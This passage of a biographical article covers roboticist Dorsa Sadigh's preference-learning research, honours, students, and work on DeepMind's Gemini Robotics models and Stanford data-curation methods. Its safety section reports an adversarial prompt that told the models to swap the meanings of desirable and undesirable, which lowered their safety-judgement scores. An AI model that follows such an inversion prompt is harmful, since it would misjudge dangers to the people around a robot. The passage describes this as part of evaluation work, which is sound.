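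Hejna and colleagues proved that this procedure finds the best policy if people do judge by regret and supply unlimited comparisons. With limited data, many policies fit the comparisons equally well, including some that favour actions missing from the recordings. The version used in practice therefore gives the rejected clip less weight in the formula, which favours policies that stay close to the recorded actions.

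Hejna and colleagues tested the method on six tasks with a simulated robot arm, using recordings from policies that succeeded about half the time. With direct readings of the arm's state and few comparisons per clip, it beat the earlier methods on five of the six tasks. With camera images and few comparisons, it roughly matched the main two-stage rival, but trained in 10.2 hours instead of 16.5 and used 2.1 million parameters instead of 9.6 million. A program generated the preferences in these tests from regret, so the data fitted the method's central assumption. Hejna and colleagues argue that these preferences should have helped the rival method too.

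Results with real human preferences were more mixed. The data came from simulated walking and hopping robots, with 100 human comparisons for each "expert" set and 500 for each "replay" set. Both competing methods in the table fit a reward function first.

| Data set | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | Contrastive Preference Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, expert | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker, replay | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
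| Hopper, expert | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, replay | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

Hejna and colleagues suspect that the walker result was poor because a single person had labelled the clips by rules fixed in advance rather than by regret. If they are right, the result shows how much the method depends on its assumption that people judge by regret. There were also too few comparisons to train the policy directly, so the researchers first trained a model to predict which whole clip the person would prefer, and used its predictions as extra data. This model isn't a reward function, because it doesn't score individual actions, but it brings back a second stage of training.

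The paper also shows that Direct Preference Optimization, a method for fine-tuning language models that Rafailov and others published earlier in 2023, is the special case in which both clips are one step long and start from the same situation. Other researchers have since built on the longer-clip version in papers such as *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025).

### Teaching, promotion and honours

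Sadigh has mainly taught CS 221 (on the principles and techniques of artificial intelligence) and Principles of Robot Autonomy II. Stanford lists her as teaching CS 221 every autumn from 2022 to 2024 and the robotics course each following winter. For 2025–26, when she was on partial leave, it lists only independent study.

Sadigh was still an assistant professor when she gave a talk on 20 January 2023 (Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute, *Learning Representations for Interactive Robotics*). She had become an associate professor by 3 February 2025, when Stanford HAI (2025) named her one of six new senior fellows, bringing the total to 22. Senior fellows are Stanford professors who also hold a position at the institute, where they help lead its AI research and work with colleagues from other fields. Sadigh had previously been a faculty affiliate of the institute.

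In January 2025 she received the Presidential Early Career Award for Scientists and Engineers. The White House's *President Biden Honors Nearly 400 Federally Funded Early-Career Scientists* (2025) calls it the US government's highest honour for early-career researchers and lists her under the Department of Defense. Stanford News (2022) reported her Sloan fellowship, worth $75,000 over two years, and the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Early Academic Career Award in Robotics and Automation* gives the citation for her award from the society. The Air Force Research Laboratory names the project it supported. An IEEE Control Systems Society biography lists the four awards at the foot of the table but does not date them.

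| Year | Honour | Awarding body | Work or theme cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 35 Innovators Under 35 | MIT Technology Review | Using simulation to teach robots to collaborate better with people |
| 2021 | Research Grant | Okawa Foundation | Adaptive human-robot interaction |
| 2022 | Sloan Research Fellowship | Alfred P. Sloan Foundation | |
| 2022 | Early Academic Career Award | IEEE Robotics and Automation Society | Learning and control algorithms for interactive robotics |
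| 2025 | Presidential Early Career Award for Scientists and Engineers | US government | |
| 2025 | Early Career Spotlight | Robotics: Science and Systems | |
| | CAREER award | National Science Foundation | |
| | Young Investigator Award | Office of Naval Research | |
| | Young Investigator Award | Air Force Office of Scientific Research | Adaptive conventions for trustworthy human-robot interaction |
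| | Young Faculty Award | Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) | |

### The group and its alumni

In August 2026 the group had twelve doctoral students and one master's student, according to Stanford ILIAD's *People*. Six of the doctoral students had a second adviser. For four of them, this was Chelsea Finn, who co-wrote the air hockey paper and *Contrastive Preference Learning*.

The same page lists the next jobs of 13 former doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. Three became assistant professors: Bıyık at the University of Southern California, Losey at Virginia Tech and Yuchen Cui at the University of California, Los Angeles. Andy Shih and Minae Kwon went to Anthropic, and Priya Sundaresan and Shuang Li went to Google DeepMind. One each joined Walden Robotics, Figure AI and the Toyota Research Institute. Joey Hejna, the lead author of *Contrastive Preference Learning*,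 went to Cursor, which makes AI tools for programmers. The remaining two went into finance.

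## Google DeepMind research and present position, to December 2026

Alongside her Stanford post, Sadigh does research at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. It is unclear when she started. A biography for her talk *Aligning Robots with Human Preferences* mentions only Stanford. It calls her an assistant professor and includes an award from 2022, so it dates from between 2022 and early 2025. By 2023 she was publishing with people who later built DeepMind's robot models, though this doesn't establish that she worked there. Stanford ILIAD lists two such papers from November 2023, *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* and *Robots That Ask For Help*.

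Her title is also uncertain. Her 2025 biography in Robotics: Science and Systems' *Early Career Spotlight* describes her as a research scientist at DeepMind. LLMpeople, an online directory of AI researchers, lists her as a "visiting faculty researcher" in an entry last reviewed on 29 March 2026, which links to her homepage and a DeepMind profile. "Visiting" generally refers to academics who keep their university job, while "research scientist" is an ordinary staff title. Her title may have changed, or one of the descriptions may be imprecise.

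Stanford lists her as on partial leave from 1 June 2025 to 31 May 2027 and gives no reason.

### How Gemini Robotics works

One of Sadigh's earlier projects with Google researchers was AutoRT (2024), a system for running a fleet of robots. A language model proposed tasks, and the system used written safety rules to filter out unsuitable ones. Sadigh wrote the paper with more than 20 colleagues.

*Gemini Robotics* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025), which DeepMind published in March 2025, was a much larger effort. It lists more than 100 authors in alphabetical order, so the list doesn't show which parts Sadigh worked on. Annie Xie, who led the air hockey study at Stanford, is also an author, and the team thanks Anca Dragan in the acknowledgements.

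Gemini Robotics is a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that takes images and instructions and outputs robot movements. As a policy it has the form

(a₁, a₂, …, a_k) = π(images, instruction)

where each a is a command to the robot's arms and grippers, and the k commands make up a "chunk". Unlike the 2016 driving planner, Gemini Robotics has no explicit reward function to search with. The team trained it to predict the actions that a skilled operator would take.

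Those operators controlled a fleet of ALOHA 2 robots remotely for 12 months and recorded thousands of hours of demonstrations. An ALOHA 2 robot has two arms mounted at a table, each with a two-fingered gripper. The team also trained the model on web documents, code, images, audio and video, so that general knowledge could help it handle unfamiliar objects and requests.

Large models respond slowly, and an arm that stops to wait for each command moves in jerks. The team therefore split the model in two. The larger part runs in the cloud and responds in under 160 milliseconds. It is a compressed version of Gemini Robotics-ER, a model that answers questions about physical scenes. A smaller decoder on the robot's computer turns the larger part's output into commands. The whole process takes about 250 milliseconds, but the robot can still carry out 50 commands a second because each response contains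 a chunk of them. The arms carry out 12 or 13 commands while waiting for the next chunk, so each chunk must contain at least that many for the motion to stay smooth. The drawback is that the robot always acts on a view of the world that is about a quarter of a second old.

Gemini Robotics-ER can also control a robot by itself, without training on robot actions. It can write code that calls functions such as "open gripper", look at the result and revise the code. Or the team can put ten demonstrations into its prompt as text, and it produces a similar movement for a new situation. The success rates on a real robot were as follows.

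| Method | Passing a banana between arms | Folding a dress | Wiping up a stain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 30% | 0% | 44% |
| Following ten demonstrations | 70% | 56% | 67% |

Each figure comes from only nine or ten attempts, but it is clear that the model failed on the dress because it couldn't place its grasps precisely enough. The full vision-language-action model outputs the movements directly instead of going through code or text.

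### What the robots could do

The team compared Gemini Robotics with two other models on real robots. One was the team's own version of π0, an existing vision-language-action model, and the other was a diffusion policy, which generates a movement by refining random noise. All three trained on the same mixture of data. Without further training, Gemini Robotics succeeded more than 80% of the time on half of 20 household and office tasks. It was the only one of the three that ever wrapped a wire around a pair of headphones, but inserting a shoelace remained difficult.

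Sadigh's own research shows most clearly in the next test, which measured how well the robots coped with change. For the types of change, the team cites a taxonomy by Jensen Gao, Suneel Belkhale, Sadigh and three others, all of whom also co-wrote *Gemini Robotics*. The taxonomy first appeared in 2025, and Stanford ILIAD dates its journal publication, titled *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, to January 2026. In her spotlight abstract, Sadigh calls it StarGen and names visual, semantic and behavioural dimensions, which roughly match the three types of change in the DeepMind test.

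| What changes | DeepMind's term | StarGen's nearest term | Example from the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scene | Visual | Visual | Different lighting, or extra objects on the table |
| The request | Instruction | Semantic | The same request in Spanish, or with typing errors |
| The movement | Action | Behavioural | Folding a dress of an unfamiliar size |

Separate scores are useful because an average can hide a weakness. Suppose one robot scores 90% under new lighting and 10% when objects move, while another scores 50% on both. Their averages are the same, but the first robot mostly needs practice with new object positions, while the second needs practice with new lighting as well.

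Gemini Robotics beat both rivals on all three types of change, across 85 tasks. It made some progress even where they failed completely, such as when instructions were in a new language. The scores counted partial progress, so a higher score didn't always mean a finished task. Computing power also wasn't equal, since the rivals ran on a single workstation and Gemini Robotics ran mostly in the cloud.

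For six harder tasks, the team trained the model further on 2,000 to 5,000 demonstrations of each. These specialised versions succeeded 79% of the time on average. One packed a lunch bag in all 20 attempts, sliding bread into a narrow plastic bag, zipping it shut and closing a container of grapes. That is a small sample, though, and a robot with a true success rate of 86% would have about a 5% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row. When the team trained the network on these demonstrations without the earlier robot data, it couldn't do any of the six tasks.

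Shorter tasks needed much less data. With at most 100 demonstrations, which took between 15 minutes and an hour to record, the model succeeded more than 70% of the time on seven of eight tasks.

These tests measured whether the robot completed its task. *Gemini Robotics* contains little like Sadigh's driving studies, which measured how people reacted to a machine. The closest example is a card game in which the robot had to wait for a person to play before playing its own card.

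### Safety without a complete rulebook

Some of a robot's safety rules are easy to write down. It must not hit obstacles, leave its workspace or press too hard. The Gemini Robotics Team leaves these rules to conventional low-level controllers, which the model needs to work with. Sadigh wrote rules of this kind in temporal logic at Berkeley.

Other rules depend on common sense. A robot shouldn't put a soft toy on a hot stove or serve peanuts to someone with an allergy, and nobody can list every rule like this. Sadigh and her advisers had faced a similar problem in their 2016 white paper. The DeepMind team trains models on examples and tests their judgement.

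The tests come from ASIMOV, a collection of safety questions that DeepMind researchers released at the same time. Some draw on real injury records. In one question, an 82-year-old is reaching for a mug on a high shelf, and the instruction is to balance on a chair. Gemini Robotics-ER labelled the instruction a violation of its safety rules and suggested asking someone for help or using a step stool with handrails. The score measures how often the model's yes-or-no answers match those of human assessors.

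Gemini Robotics-ER did about as well as Gemini 2.0 Flash, the general model it came from. Both did better with a "constitution", a set of written principles in the prompt. Their scores fell when an adversarial prompt told them to swap the meanings of desirable and undesirable, but they fell less with the constitution and further training. The team separately trained the model to refuse requests to point at things in an image when the answer would involve bias, which raised its refusal rate from 20% to 96%.

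The team describes the results as "some initial assurances", and that caution is justified. The safety questions went to the model that answers in text, not to the one that controls the arms, and a model that gives the right answer about a chair may still move an arm unsafely. The score also covers only the questions asked, unlike the guarantee that came with Sadigh's 2015 controller.

### The 2025 successor

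DeepMind described the next version in *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, a technical report from October 2025. It isn't clear whether Sadigh worked on it, but it uses an idea from her earlier research. In 2024 she and Belkhale, then her doctoral student, published RT-H with colleagues, several of whom later worked on Gemini Robotics. Given an instruction, the RT-H model first describes the motion in a short phrase, such as "move the arm forward", and then produces the movement. In her spotlight abstract Sadigh calls these phrases "language motions" and uses them to combine data from different sources. For example, picking up a cup and opening a drawer both involve closing the gripper, so demonstrations of one can help with the other.

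The 1.5 model can likewise write out its next step before it moves, a method for which the team cites a 2024 paper by Belkhale and colleagues. When a water bottle slipped from a humanoid robot's right hand and landed near its left, the model next wrote an instruction to pick it up with the left. Writing out the steps improved the model's progress on tasks with several stages. The team argues that it also makes the robot safer, because people can see what it is about to do. That argument depends on the arms doing what the text describes, and the team supports it with examples, not measurements.

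DeepMind calls this process "thinking." Ravinder Dahiya, an engineer whom Northeastern Global News (2025) interviewed about the model, said the robot isn't really thinking independently and that its abilities depend on large amounts of good training data.

For longer jobs, a second model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, makes the plan, searches the web if necessary and passes one step at a time to the model that moves the arms. The team also tried Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model, as the planner.

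| Cause of failure | Gemini 2.5 Flash as planner | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 as planner |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
| Ending a step too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| Arms failing to complete a step | 13% | 9% |
| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

With the general planner, bad plans caused more failures than clumsy arms did. The specialised planner halved the total, mostly by making better plans.

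A single version of the 1.5 model can control the Apollo humanoid, ALOHA and a pair of Franka industrial arms. Some skills carried over from one robot to another. For example, Apollo could do tasks that only ALOHA had practised. However, the model sometimes needed adjustment, and the team trained it further on the Franka arms before the long tests. On safety, the team released a harder version of ASIMOV with video questions, and the new planner recognised risks better than its predecessor.

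### Better data at Stanford

Sadigh's Stanford group was working on similar models at the same time. Stanford ILIAD lists her as a co-author of Octo and OpenVLA, two robot models from 2024 with openly available code. A university group can't easily collect as much data as a company that records demonstrations on a fleet of robots for a year, so it has more reason to ask which data are worth having.

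ReMix (2024), by Joey Hejna, Sadigh and three others, is about how much of each existing dataset to train on. Engineers often set these proportions by judgement or treat all datasets equally. ReMix uses distributionally robust optimisation to look for the mixture that gives the best result on whichever dataset the robot handles worst.

In an invented example, a robot trains on kitchen, office and workshop data. One mixture of the data gives error rates of 10%, 20% and 60% on the three, and another gives 30%, 35% and 40%. The first has a lower average error (30% against 35%), but ReMix would choose the second because its worst error is 40% instead of 60%. That choice suits a robot that might work in any of the three places better than one that will only work in the kitchen.

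The method needed changes for robots because their data come from machines with different controls and ways of moving. Hejna and colleagues put the actions on a common scale, divided them into discrete steps and stopped training early. According to the abstract on Stanford HAI's profile of Sadigh, the resulting proportions beat equal ones by over 40% on average, and beat proportions chosen by people by over 20% on the datasets used to train RT-X, a family of robot models from a large research collaboration.

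In 2025, the group presented RoboCrowd, which Sadigh describes in her spotlight abstract as a way to gather new demonstrations through crowdsourcing and well-designed incentives. The group followed it in 2026 with RoboCade, which turns data collection into a game. Crowdsourcing can bring in more people than a laboratory could hire, but their skill will vary, and a model that imitates them can pick up their mistakes. In another 2025 paper, *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, Sadigh and colleagues from Stanford and DeepMind studied how to select demonstrations after collecting them.

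### Public statements

Sadigh's 2025 spotlight talk was titled "From Dirt to Data: How Gardening Taught me about Generalist Robot Policies". In the abstract, she compares building such policies to growing a garden, and likens pollinating flowers by hand with a paintbrush to the work of getting the policies to generalise. She thinks vision-language models are strong at perception but need help to turn what they perceive into physical action. The aids she suggests include language motions, boxes drawn around objects and sketched paths for the arm to follow. She ends with Gemini Robotics, which she calls steerable and interactive, and its potential to shape how people and robots interact.

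She also organised a robotics conference at Stanford with Karen Liu and Allison Okamura, held on 1 April (Stanford HAI, *Robotics in a Human-Centered World*, 2025). Stanford HAI's account of the day quotes her as saying that advances in hardware had finally made it possible to think about how large AI models could influence robots that act physically.

Other speakers were more sceptical, or focused more on how robots should treat people. Rodney Brooks, an emeritus professor at MIT, said a robot would need at least a decade of steady improvement after a laboratory demonstration to become reliable and affordable. He also said people will reject robots that intervene unnecessarily or fail to show respect. James Landay, a co-director of HAI, urged researchers to consider how robots should be designed as well as what they can do. Steven Collins, a Stanford engineer, warned that robots could concentrate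 wealth even as they take over dangerous jobs.

Brooks's point about respect applies to Sadigh's earlier research, in which a robot car slowed drivers who had never agreed to it. She doesn't address that question in her abstract or her quoted remark, nor does she give a view there on AI regulation or the wider risks of AI. The closest she comes in print is *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a paper she wrote with 31 others on the weaknesses of a training method related to her own work on preferences.

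### Posts in 2026

In June 2026 Stanford still listed Sadigh as an associate professor, HAI fellow and member of the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute. In August the Stanford ILIAD group listed her as its only faculty member. The latest dated evidence for her DeepMind role is the March directory entry. By Stanford's dates, her partial leave had almost six months left in December 2026.
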